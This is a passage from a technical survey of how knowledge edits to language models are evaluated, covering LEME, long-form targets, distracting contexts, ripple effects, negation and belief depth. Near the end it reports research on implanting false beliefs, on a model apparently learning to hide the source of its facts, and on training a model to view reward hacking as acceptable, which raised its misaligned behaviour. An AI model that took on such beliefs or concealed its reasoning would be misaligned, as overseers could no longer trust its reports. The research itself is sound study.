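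People noticed a loss of fluency that the automatic score didn't reflect. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from GPT-2 XL for 50 different edits, made with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, which limits weight changes. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic fluency scores were almost identical, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning.

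### Consistency as shared vocabulary

Their other score, consistency, compares the generated text with Wikipedia articles about things that share the new attribute. For the Gazi University edit, these are articles about other organisations with headquarters in Glasgow. The score represents each text as a list of word weights. A word's weight is its frequency in the text multiplied by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer texts (TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency). If $u$ and $v$ are the weight vectors of the generated text and the reference text, the score is their cosine similarity:

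$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The similarity score is 0 if the texts share no weighted words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Papers report it multiplied by 100.

A consistency score is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score. GPT-2 XL scores 31.9 before any edit, probably because texts about any two universities share many words, regardless of location. ROME raises the score to 41.9 and plain fine-tuning to 40.5, so most of each score was there before the edit.

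Because the score ignores word order, a passage can do well by using the right vocabulary without stating the new fact. The made-up sentence "Gazi University has no connection with Glasgow or any other part of Scotland" contains just the kind of words that raise the score. In a real example from the volunteers' comparison, one edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana. ROME's text began with the Chinese coming back to Shanghai, then turned to China's economic slowdown and the falling yuan. It never said that the two cities were twinned, yet all three raters judged it the most consistent with the edit.

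Rosati and colleagues later compared both scores with human ratings, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which runs from −1 to 1. The consistency score had almost no correlation with ratings of whether old facts about the subject stayed true ($\rho = 0.06$). This comparison is a little unfair, since Meng and colleagues designed the score to detect the new attribute.

More surprisingly, fluency correlated negatively with how natural a passage sounded ($\rho = -0.57$). Length may be the reason. Raters found the human-written passages the most natural, and the sample paragraph given to their writers has about 80 words, which limits its entropy to 6.3 bits. Unedited Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 8.2 bits, which requires roughly 300 words.

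### Two passages for every edit

These ratings are part of LEME (long-form evaluation of model editing), the protocol that Rosati and colleagues built to replace such scores. LEME uses two prompts for each edit. The subject prompt asks for an article about the edit's subject, and the related prompt asks for one about something closely connected to it. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the related prompt is about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands.

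Each prompt also lists properties that the article must cover, such as the city, country and architect, without giving their values. The model has to fill in the values itself, which shows whether the edit changed any of them. The researchers found the related subjects by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts, for the item that shares the most properties with both the subject and the old answer. They built 3,867 pairs of prompts from CounterFact and 3,522 from zsRE.

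The model writes the two passages separately. Rosati and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that keeps most of the model's randomness, because greedy decoding gave much worse scores. Raters then answer nine questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The questions fall into six groups:

| Measure | Questions | What the rater judges | Agreement among people | Agreement of machine raters with people |
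|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit consistency | 2 | Whether the subject passage treats the new fact as true and the related passage does not contradict it | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Factual consistency | 2 | Whether most old facts are still true in each passage, leaving the new fact aside | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Internal consistency | 2 | Whether each passage avoids contradicting itself | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Cross-passage consistency | 1 | Whether the two passages avoid contradicting each other | 0.01 | 0.16 |
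| Topicality | 1 | Whether each passage stays on its subject | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Naturalness | 1 | Whether a person might have written the passages | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The human raters' agreement on self-contradiction was no better than chance.

Those raters were computer science students, each of whom rated nine pairs of passages. The pairs covered 12 CounterFact edits, each in three versions: passages from unedited Llama-2-7b-chat, passages from the same model after a ROME edit, and articles that the researchers wrote as if the edit were true. After a first round with poor agreement, four new volunteers replaced raters who had given low-quality answers. Overall agreement rose only from 0.30 to about 0.35.

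The human ratings were too few to train on, so the researchers had GPT-4 rate passages from another 100 pairs of prompts, using the students' instructions. They used these 7,164 ratings to train nine copies, one for each question, of DeBERTaV3, a small language model suited to classification. Overall agreement with the human ratings was 0.45 for these copies and 0.62 for copies also trained on human ratings. The paper reports 0.62 both for copies trained on half of the human ratings and for copies trained on all of them. Training on all of them leaves no human ratings for an independent test.

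LEME also includes a classifier that checks individual claims. Given a passage and a claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", it predicts whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Four of the researchers labelled 726 such pairs with an agreement of about 0.65, which suggests that claims are easier to judge consistently than whole passages. They trained the classifier on 80% of the pairs, and it was right on 85% of the rest. Always answering "supports" would be right about 41% of the time, and GPT-4 with eight examples reached 72%.

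### Strong edits and factual drift

The main experiment covered 100 CounterFact edits and 100 zsRE items, each of which the researchers edited once towards a false answer and once towards the true one. IKE is an in-context editor. FT is fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes. The machine raters gave Llama-2-7b-chat these average scores:

| Editor | Edit consistency, subject | Edit consistency, related | Factual consistency, subject | Factual consistency, related | Internal consistency, subject | Cross-passage consistency | Topicality | Naturalness |
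|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| FT | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

ROME and MEMIT had the highest edit consistency in the subject passages, but many old facts about the subject also changed, which Rosati and colleagues call factual drift. For example, after a MEMIT edit to GPT-J changed the French actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to a place in Poland, the passage about her teacher, Denis d'Inès, gave his birthplace as Krakow.

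The paper concludes that ROME and MEMIT drift much more than other methods. Its scores support this when the two are compared with IKE and MEND, but not with fine-tuning, which lowered factual consistency on this model almost as much. On the CounterFact edits alone, fine-tuning scored 1.5 for factual consistency in the subject passages, between ROME's 1.4 and MEMIT's 1.6. Its text was also by far the least natural, scoring 3.6 against ROME's 6.1.

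MEND avoided drift on those edits mainly by changing very little. It scored 1.6 for edit consistency, compared with 1.2 for the unedited model. IKE's good average also depends on zsRE, since IKE scored only 2.5 on CounterFact. No editor made this model's passages consistently state a false CounterFact answer without changing many other facts, although the paper reports no significant correlation between edit consistency and factual consistency.

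ROME and MEMIT did much worse on GPT-J, where they scored 2.8 and 2.1 for edit consistency, compared with 1.3 before editing. MEND scored highest on that model, but reached only 3.2. The finding that ROME and MEMIT make consistent edits therefore depends mostly on results from the Llama models.

The zsRE baseline also has a problem. The paper gives each unedited model the same scores for true and false edits, including edit consistency. But on the paper's short-answer test, the unedited Llama-2-7b-chat gave the edit target for 58% of the true edits and 24% of the false ones, so its passages should not agree equally well with both. One of the two sets probably lacks a proper baseline.

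An edit should cause some drift. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the park around it should be in Rome too, and the survey instructions for edit consistency give a passage that says so as an example of a good answer. But the instructions for factual consistency give "The Champ de Mars is situated in Rome" as an example of a bad answer, because the park was in Paris before the edit. A model that correctly extends an edit to related facts will therefore lose points for factual drift. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that some drift may be desirable.

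Necessary changes seem to explain only part of the drift, because articles that people wrote as if the edits were true still scored higher than ROME for factual consistency. However, the writers had a list of the true values for each property, while the model had to recall them.

### A passage that turns Milan into Tokyo

A MEMIT edit to Llama-2-7b-chat moved Milan to Japan. The model's passage begins by calling Milan "the capital and largest city of Japan" and an important centre in East Asia. The next sentence is about the legislature of Tokyo, and from then on Milan does not appear. Split into single claims, the passage looks like this:

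| Claim | Relation to the edit |
|---|---|
| Milan is in Japan | The new fact |
| Milan is the capital of Japan | Does not follow from the edit |
| Milan is the largest city in Japan | Does not follow from the edit |
| Milan is a major centre in East Asia | Fits the new location |
| The legislature of Tokyo is the National Diet | Wrong subject, and false, because the Diet is Japan's national parliament |
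| The executive of Tokyo is its governor | Wrong subject |

A search for "Japan" would pass this text on the first sentence alone. The fluency score would detect little repetition, and the consistency score would probably rise with every mention of Japanese institutions. The LEME question on topicality addresses the main fault, but the human raters hardly agreed in their answers to it.

An edit can also make a model describe one person as two different people. After MEMIT gave the French writer Paul Guimard a Russian birthplace, the subject passage described a cosplayer born in Russia in 1985. The related passage, about the writer Benoîte Groult, still described Guimard as her friend and fellow feminist. Each passage makes sense alone, so only comparing them shows that the edit created a new person instead of changing the old one.

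### Why short-answer scores predict so little

Rosati and colleagues found only weak correlations between edit consistency and short-answer scores. The correlation was lowest with edit success, slightly higher with generalisation (0.13), and highest with locality and portability (the ability to use the new fact in related questions). Even at the highest value, 0.17, one ranking accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Correlations between short-answer scores and both factual and internal consistency ranged from −0.08 to 0.05.

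They conclude that LEME measures something new. But two scores for the same property can also show a weak correlation if either one is noisy. Roughly,

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_{\text{long}}\, r_{\text{short}}},$$

where each $r$ is the reliability of a score, the share of its variation that is not noise. If the agreement among human raters is used as a rough value for $r_{\text{long}}$, edit consistency has a reliability of 0.55. A perfectly reliable short test would then turn the observed 0.17 into a true correlation of 0.23, and a short test with a reliability of 0.5 would turn it into 0.32. Disagreement between raters is therefore unlikely to hide a strong relationship here.

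The same argument fails for internal consistency. Its reliability was close to zero, so its observed correlations would be close to zero even if the true correlations were strong. The scores also hardly varied, with almost every editor averaging between 6.7 and 7.0 for the internal consistency of related passages, so they could not track another measure. We therefore cannot tell from the paper's data whether short answers predict self-contradiction.

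Factual consistency lies between the two. Correcting for its reliability of 0.21 would raise the largest positive correlation from 0.05 to about 0.11, which is still weak, but a correction based on such poor agreement is unreliable.

Lack of variation is less likely to explain the result for edit consistency if the correlation covers all the editors together, because their short-answer edit success on CounterFact ranged from 1% to 98%. Within a single editor, there can be too little variation to measure a correlation well. For example, ROME succeeded on 97% of these edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, leaving only three failures in 100 edits.

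Each editor's averages give clearer evidence than the correlations, because random noise would largely cancel out over 100 edits. On GPT-J, MEND passed the short test on 91% of CounterFact edits, but its passages scored only 1.3 for edit consistency, barely above the unedited model's 1.1. On Llama-2-7b-chat, FT passed the short test on only 31% of edits but had the highest edit consistency, 5.9.

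These gaps show that the two tests disagree, but they do not always show that the longer test is better. FT's low score on the short test may come from a scoring rule that penalises full-sentence answers. MEND's gap is harder to dismiss, because it gave correct short answers but incorrect passages.

Length alone would weaken the relationship too. An edited model that gives the new fact in 95% of the places where the fact matters would do very well on a short test. But if errors were independent, a passage with ten such places would be free of errors only 60% of the time.

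Randomly sampling a single passage per prompt also adds noise, which agreement between raters does not capture. A tester can measure this noise by generating two passages for each edit and correlating their scores. If the scores of two passages from the same edited model correlate only weakly, the tester cannot expect a short answer to predict either score well.

### Targets that are whole paragraphs

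LEME makes a short edit and then prompts the model for long text. In other tests, the edit target is itself a paragraph. *Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of this kind, UnKEBench, because users often want an informative text and not just a name. One of its questions is about Charles Strachey's key contributions to British politics and law in the 19th century.

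Such targets are difficult for editors like ROME and MEMIT, which attach the new fact to the subject of a sentence, because a paragraph may have many subjects. To find out how much the subject matters, Deng and colleagues applied both editors at the last token of ordinary short questions instead of at the subject. ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1%, and on paraphrased questions from 68.4% to 23.6%. MEMIT's accuracy fell similarly.

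Length is a separate difficulty. In *AnyEdit*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) cut the same targets to different lengths and found that MEMIT-style edits worked less well as the targets grew. Using the same texts is a good control, because long and short targets would otherwise also differ in content. Their method splits the target into chunks and edits the model once for each chunk, with the earlier chunks already in place. They tested it on UnKEBench and on AKEW, another benchmark with long targets, whose longest entry has 156 tokens. They also built EditEverything, a dataset that includes mathematics, code and news, with entries of up to 458 tokens.

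Exact match is far too strict for long targets. If a model had an independent 99% chance of getting each token right, it would reproduce a 156-token target exactly 21% of the time and a 458-token target 1% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore measure how similar the output is to the target, with one score for shared words and one for similar meaning.

ROUGE is the score for shared words. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words that the output and the reference have in common. Dividing this count by the length of the output gives the precision $P$, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall $R$. The usual summary is

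$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

ROUGE-2 does the same with bigrams. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

BERTScore replaces identical words with similar ones. A language model turns every token into a vector that depends on the surrounding text, and each reference token $y_i$ is paired with the most similar output token $\hat{y}_j$:

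$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(y_i, \hat{y}_j).$$

A matching formula gives the precision. BERTScore can give credit for "wrote" where the reference has "authored", whereas ROUGE would count it as an error.

Neither score depends much on whether a particular fact is right. Suppose the reference is "Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019 after he defeated Jeremy Hunt", and the output is "Jeremy Hunt became prime minister in July 2019 after he defeated Boris Johnson". The output names the wrong prime minister, but it contains the same 13 words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1.00. Its ROUGE-2 is 0.83 and its ROUGE-L is 0.69.

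An error of this kind barely changes the score of a whole paragraph. One wrong name in 156 words leaves ROUGE-1 at 0.99. If BERTScore gives the wrong name a similarity of 0.8 to the right one, its recall falls by about 0.001. An accurate paraphrase that shares only half its words with the reference would score much lower on ROUGE-1, at 0.50.

Overlap scores still agree partly with human judgment. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison of simple automatic scores with human ratings, ROUGE had a correlation of 0.46 with factual consistency, and BERTScore had one of 0.41. A general-purpose model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another did better on edit consistency, with a correlation of 0.68. These figures come from few passages and concern different questions, but they suggest that overlap scores are reasonable for initial filtering and should not be relied on for the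 final evaluation.

Jiang and colleagues also vary the question, scoring the output on the original question, a paraphrase, and sub-questions that each concern only part of the paragraph. The original question mostly tests whether the model can recite the text. The paraphrase tests whether the recitation depends on the exact wording of the prompt. The sub-questions test whether the model can retrieve one detail without first writing everything that comes before it.

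Sub-questions make wrong details easier to spot because each answer is short, but wrong answers can still get partial credit from overlap scores. Suppose a model is asked who became prime minister in July 2019 and writes "Jeremy Hunt became prime minister." Its answer shares three of five words with the correct answer, "Boris Johnson became prime minister," and scores 0.60. If both answers were just names, the score would be 0. For sub-questions with short answers, the scoring rules for short answers usually work better.

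### Checking one claim at a time

The LEME classifier avoids averaging over words by testing the passage against a fixed list of claims: the new fact, the old one and other known facts about the subject. A wrong birthplace then counts as one contradicted claim, however long the passage is.

With such a list, a tester can also separate damage from changes that the edit requires. Suppose the list has ten old facts about the Eiffel Tower, and three of them, such as its country, should change when the tower moves to Rome. If the edited model's passage contradicts those three and one other, raw drift is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Leaving out the three required changes reduces it to 1 out of 7, or 14%. Before reading any output, the tester should decide which facts must change. The tester should also score the unedited model on the same list, because it will get some facts wrong too.

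A fixed list misses claims that nobody thought to include. It might contain Milan's country and region, but it is unlikely to include the statement that Milan is the capital of Japan. To catch such inventions, the tester has to split the passage into single claims, as in the table about Milan, and check each one. The fixed list is still useful because claims taken from the passage cannot show what the passage left out.

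Splitting a passage requires judgement about what counts as one claim. "Milan, the capital and largest city of Japan" contains at least three, and a different split would change the percentages. Pronouns need replacing with names, because "He was born in Paris" can't be checked without knowing who "he" is. If a language model splits the passage and checks the claims, it needs validation against human labels, as with any LLM judge.

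Self-contradiction is the hardest fault to find automatically, because the tester must compare claims in pairs. A passage with 20 claims has 190 pairs. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of consistent pairs, and its errors were independent, it would report at least one false contradiction in 85% of consistent passages of this length. Comparing only claims about the same property, such as two statements about who made the iPod, greatly reduces the number of pairs. People can then check the few pairs the classifier flags, which is easier than judging a whole passage for consistency.

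## Testing the edit in new contexts, in reasoning and under challenge

A model that answers the edit prompt with the edit target may have learned the new fact or only to write a string after certain words. To tell these apart, a tester can change the text before the prompt or the form of the question, or ask about something that follows from the fact. In the hardest tests, a second model generates arguments that the new fact is false.

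### Text before the prompt

Most editing tests give the model a prompt with no preceding text, which is rare in actual use. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHED, a dataset that puts a distracting sentence before each CounterFact prompt.

One edit changes Michael Jordan from a basketball player to a professional soccer player. The researchers looked up everything that Wikidata links directly to the subject (Jordan), the old object (basketball) and the new object (soccer). From each list, they took the ten entries that were rarest across the dataset and kept the five closest in meaning to the subject or object. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each entry, such as one about FIBA, the international basketball federation. Other sentences mention the subject or one of the objects directly.

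The edited model then writes up to 50 tokens and passes if the text contains the new object and not the old one. The success rates below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits. EMMET is a relative of MEMIT, and CoRE is the researchers' own editor.

| The sentence before the prompt contains | No edit | MEMIT | EMMET | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No sentence) | 1.3% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
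| The subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| The old object | 0.4% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 55.4% |
| The new object | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| A word related to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 89.0% |
| A word related to the old object | 0.9% | 72.7% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| A word related to the new object | 13.0% | 88.0% | 93.4% | 93.2% |

MEMIT's score fell by 18 points when the sentence contained a word related to the old object, and by 44 when it contained the old object itself. Sentences containing the new object are nearly useless as a test, because even the unedited model passed 40% of the time on them.

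EMMET looks the most robust, but its edits lowered the score on facts that should have stayed the same from the unedited model's 48.1% to 14.7%. An editor that makes the model write the target almost regardless of the prompt will do well in any context, so testers have to read these scores together with locality.

An output fails the test if it mentions the old object, even if it also gives the new fact, as in "soccer player who grew up playing basketball". The researchers chose this strict rule because edited models sometimes write the new object and then return to the old one. When the prompt came after words related to the old object, MEMIT scored 72.7% on the longer output, but 86.5% in a separate experiment that checked only the first ten tokens. If the two experiments were otherwise alike, at least 13.8% of outputs mentioned the old object only after the tenth token.

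In the same experiment's two controls, MEMIT scored 88.2% with a random word in place of the related one and 92.4% with a random sentence. The related word therefore made little difference in plain text. It mattered much more when the sentence came from the user in a chat, where MEMIT scored 73.9% with the related word and 85.2% with a random one. Park and colleagues speculate that training models to please users makes them attend too closely to what users say. Testers evaluating an edit for a chatbot should put the distracting text in the user's turn.

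CoRE changes how MEMIT prepares an edit. MEMIT searches for an internal vector that makes the target likely after several short openings, which start with generic words such as "The" or "Because". CoRE uses openings made from the subject and the two objects, and adds a penalty when the model's internal states differ between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\rVert^2.$$

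Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ after opening $i$, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the length of each state vector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. CoRE scored 10 points higher than MEMIT after words related to the old object, and the new openings alone account for about 7 of these points. After the old object itself, CoRE recovered only 9 of the 44 points MEMIT had lost, even though CoRE's openings had contained that word.

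### What follows from the new fact

When one fact changes, related facts should often change too, which researchers call ripple effects. RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark by Cohen and co-authors, tests whether an edited model also updates these related facts.

Family relations make good examples because they follow strict rules. Suppose Anna's mother is Clara, Clara's mother is Edith, and Clara also has a son, Ben. In another family, Ruth has a mother, Irene, and a daughter, Dora. An edit then changes Anna's mother from Clara to Ruth.

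| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Anna's mother? | Clara | Ruth |
| Who is Anna's maternal grandmother? | Edith | Irene |
| Who are Ruth's children? | Dora | Dora and Anna |
| Who is Ben's mother? | Clara | Clara |
| Is Ben Anna's brother? | Yes | Depends on whether they share a father |

The grandmother question takes two steps, or "hops", because the model has to combine the edited fact with another one, that Ruth's mother is Irene. If the model couldn't name Ruth's mother before the edit, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the edit worked, so the tester should first ask the unedited model about each supporting fact.

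Even with that check, a model's general weakness at combining facts can look like a failed edit. Suppose the edit holds on 95% of direct questions, the model knows the supporting fact 80% of the time, and when it knows both facts, it combines them correctly 70% of the time. If these chances are independent, the expected two-hop score is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 53%. A measured score of 50% would then be about as good as the model's performance on facts it learned in training.

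Pohl and colleagues' string search on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes get right without using the edit. For example, if an edit changes Anna's mother from Clara to Clara's sister Ruth, Anna's maternal grandmother stays the same. The tester should keep only questions whose answer the edit changes.

*CRANE* (2026) also scores the reasoning steps. It covers models that take images and text and write out their reasoning before they answer. An LLM judge reads the whole chain, and one of the four measures is whether the model used the intermediate entity (Ruth, in the family example). This can expose a lucky guess, but only for models that write out their steps. A model that answers "Irene" without mentioning Ruth may still have used the new fact.

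### Negations and true-or-false questions

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests the same edited fact with different forms of question. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. In the negation test, the prompt ends in "is not", and the model fails if it continues with "English". In the fact-checking test, the prompt contains the statement that her mother tongue is English, and the model has to reply "True" or "False".

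The researchers applied nine locate-then-edit methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. The results for MEMIT are fairly typical:

| Model and dataset | Target given on edit prompt | Target given after "is not" | Statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
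| Llama 3, Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3, MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |

The paper describes a complete collapse under negation for all nine methods on all four datasets, but on Wiki-CounterFact the edited models rarely generated the target after "is not". The claim holds for that dataset only when failure is measured by efficacy, a looser criterion. By that measure, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT fails on 80.3% of the negated prompts, though it generates the target on only 6.2% of them.

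The researchers explain the failures by comparing editing with adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give the wrong label. Both look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, so an edit might also work through a shortcut that has little to do with meaning. Locate-then-edit methods choose a weight change $\Delta$ so that

$$(W + \Delta)k \approx m,$$

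where $k$ is the input to the edited layer at the last token of the subject, and $m$ is an output that makes the target likely. Nothing in this objective tells the model when not to write "English".

In a GPT-style model, the state at "Darrieux" depends only on that token and the ones before it, so $k$ is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", and the edited layer returns the same $m$. Any difference in how the model handles the two sentences must come from the later tokens. The same is true of facts that a model learned in ordinary training. The identical $k$ therefore explains why the edit itself cannot handle negation, but it does not show that the edit bypasses meaning.

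### Whether unedited models pass the same tests

A fair comparison needs to include facts that the unedited model already gets right. If it completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", it might also write "French" after "is not", since "is not French but" is a natural continuation. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* reports no such control for either test, so we cannot tell from its results how much of the failure comes from editing.

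That baseline determines how good MEMIT's 64.6% on Multi-CounterFact is. If the unedited Llama 3 accepted 90% of the facts it knows as true, MEMIT would fall about 25 points short. If it accepted only 70%, the edited model would accept its new facts almost as often as the unedited model accepts the facts it knows.

The format may also lower the fact-checking scores. The prompt, which instructs the model to be a strict fact-checker and answer in one word, is very different from the sentence used for the edit. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adding an instruction alone lowered ROME's score by 17 points.

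The rule for excluding statements has a smaller effect. The researchers leave out statements the model called true before and after the edit, but they keep those that went from true to false and count them as failures. Suppose the unedited model calls 80 of 100 statements false and 20 true. After the edits, 52 of the 80 have become true, and 5 of the 20 have become false. The reported accuracy is 52 out of 85, or 61%, compared with 52 out of 80, or 65%, among the statements the model first called false.

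Fact-checking can also make an edit look better than it is, because every expected answer is "True". On MQuAKE, Qwen2.5 edited with EMMET answered "True" for 74.1% of the statements but produced the target answer on only 38.2% of the edit prompts. The edits may have made the model output "True" more often in general. Including the old fact, which should now be false, would show whether this happened.

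These gaps weaken the case for shortcuts but don't refute it. MEMIT's scores on the two models point to a real problem with at least some edits, but a tester needs the unedited baseline to measure how large that problem is.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested whether models treat implanted facts like facts they learned in training, which the paper calls belief depth. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model than those in most editing studies.

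One of the researchers' 24 false facts is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model uses the fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. In other tests, they challenged the fact by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns.

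The researchers compared three ways to implant a fact. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt, and the others were AlphaEdit and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). SDF trains the model on 40,000 articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

Both prompting and SDF led models to use the new fact in related tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to. Under pressure, prompted models often gave up the fact. SDF models usually kept it, and some tried to persuade their debate opponent. A model told to pretend that the fact was true also did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers, so direct questions alone cannot detect such role-play.

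The comparison with AlphaEdit is not entirely even. Each fact came with a description several paragraphs long. For AlphaEdit, the researchers had to split this description into many short statements, which often lost the context that linked them. SDF also used about 20 million tokens of training text per fact. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each statement did not consistently help, so the amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The results show that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a detailed story, but they are weaker evidence of how well it changes a single fact.

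When the researchers trained the model on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on related tasks. However, the descriptions included possible implications of the fact, so the documents may have stated some of the conclusions the model was tested on. Leaving a few implications out of the documents and testing the model on them would show how many it can work out for itself.

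The judge skipped ambiguous answers, so the scores can overstate how often a model asserted the false fact. If 30 answers out of 100 follow the false fact, 10 follow the true one and 60 are unclear, the reported rate is 75%. This affected questions about events after the model's training cutoff, which fine-tuned models refused to answer 20% of the time and the unedited model 50%.

### The role of plausibility

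The 24 facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned recent events, such as a claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group. Others contained subtle technical errors or contradicted basic science, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. SDF worked well on most of the plausible facts and much less reliably on the absurd ones. A model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

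Slocum and colleagues also measured the probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. In Ge and colleagues' CounterFact experiments, pre-edit surprisal typically accounted for only about 6%. The difference may be partly because Slocum and colleagues deliberately chose facts from both ends of the scale, which makes a relationship easier to see.

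Plausibility also affected the model's internal states. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate true from false statements using those states. A probe trained on ordinary facts classified most false facts from both SDF and prompting as true. Passing this test is weak evidence of a firm belief, because prompted models gave up the false facts under pressure. A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, classified most of the false facts as false. However, it classified as true all the SDF facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

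### Models that reason before answering

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to return to the old fact. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), editors that change the weights do worse on reasoning models than on general-purpose ones. Even when the edited model produced the correct next token, its reasoning often reverted to the outdated fact. *CRANE* gives an example in which the model's reasoning explicitly rejects the edited fact because of what the image shows.

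SDF did better. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. More reasoning barely changed how often it gave the false answer. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes, compared it with 450°F and settled on 450°F. That should count as a success, because a person who has learned a correction can also remember the old claim. A tester should fail the edit if the reasoning concludes that the old fact is true, even if the final answer gives the new one.

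Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a tag at the start. They wanted a single model that would believe any new fact placed in the tag. Under their stricter rule, a response passed only if it followed the fact and neither the reasoning nor the answer cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions about new facts, the pass rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

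These beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary SDF when a user asked whether the model was sure and then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed. Training the model with a reward for not citing the prompt raised its scores, but the researchers warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned to hide where the fact came from.

Passing the belief-depth tests also does not guarantee that an implanted belief will shape what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used SDF to teach Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that reward hacking, or cheating to score well on a task, is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view even when challenged. They then trained it on coding problems that rewarded cheating, hoping the new belief would stop it from becoming harmful in other ways. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale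 of misaligned behaviour, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models without SDF. Putting the same kind of message in the prompt during training did prevent the harm.

In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did shape the model's behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association more predictably than it can override an old one. Their result concerns a value judgement, so it may not apply to corrections of simple facts.

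### Which failures count against an edit

An edited model should also get right what follows from a correction, which the tester can look up. If the correction is that Boris Johnson has replaced Theresa May as prime minister, the model should name him as the head of the British government and describe her as a former prime minister. If the model has learned the supporting facts but still gets these wrong, the edit is incomplete.

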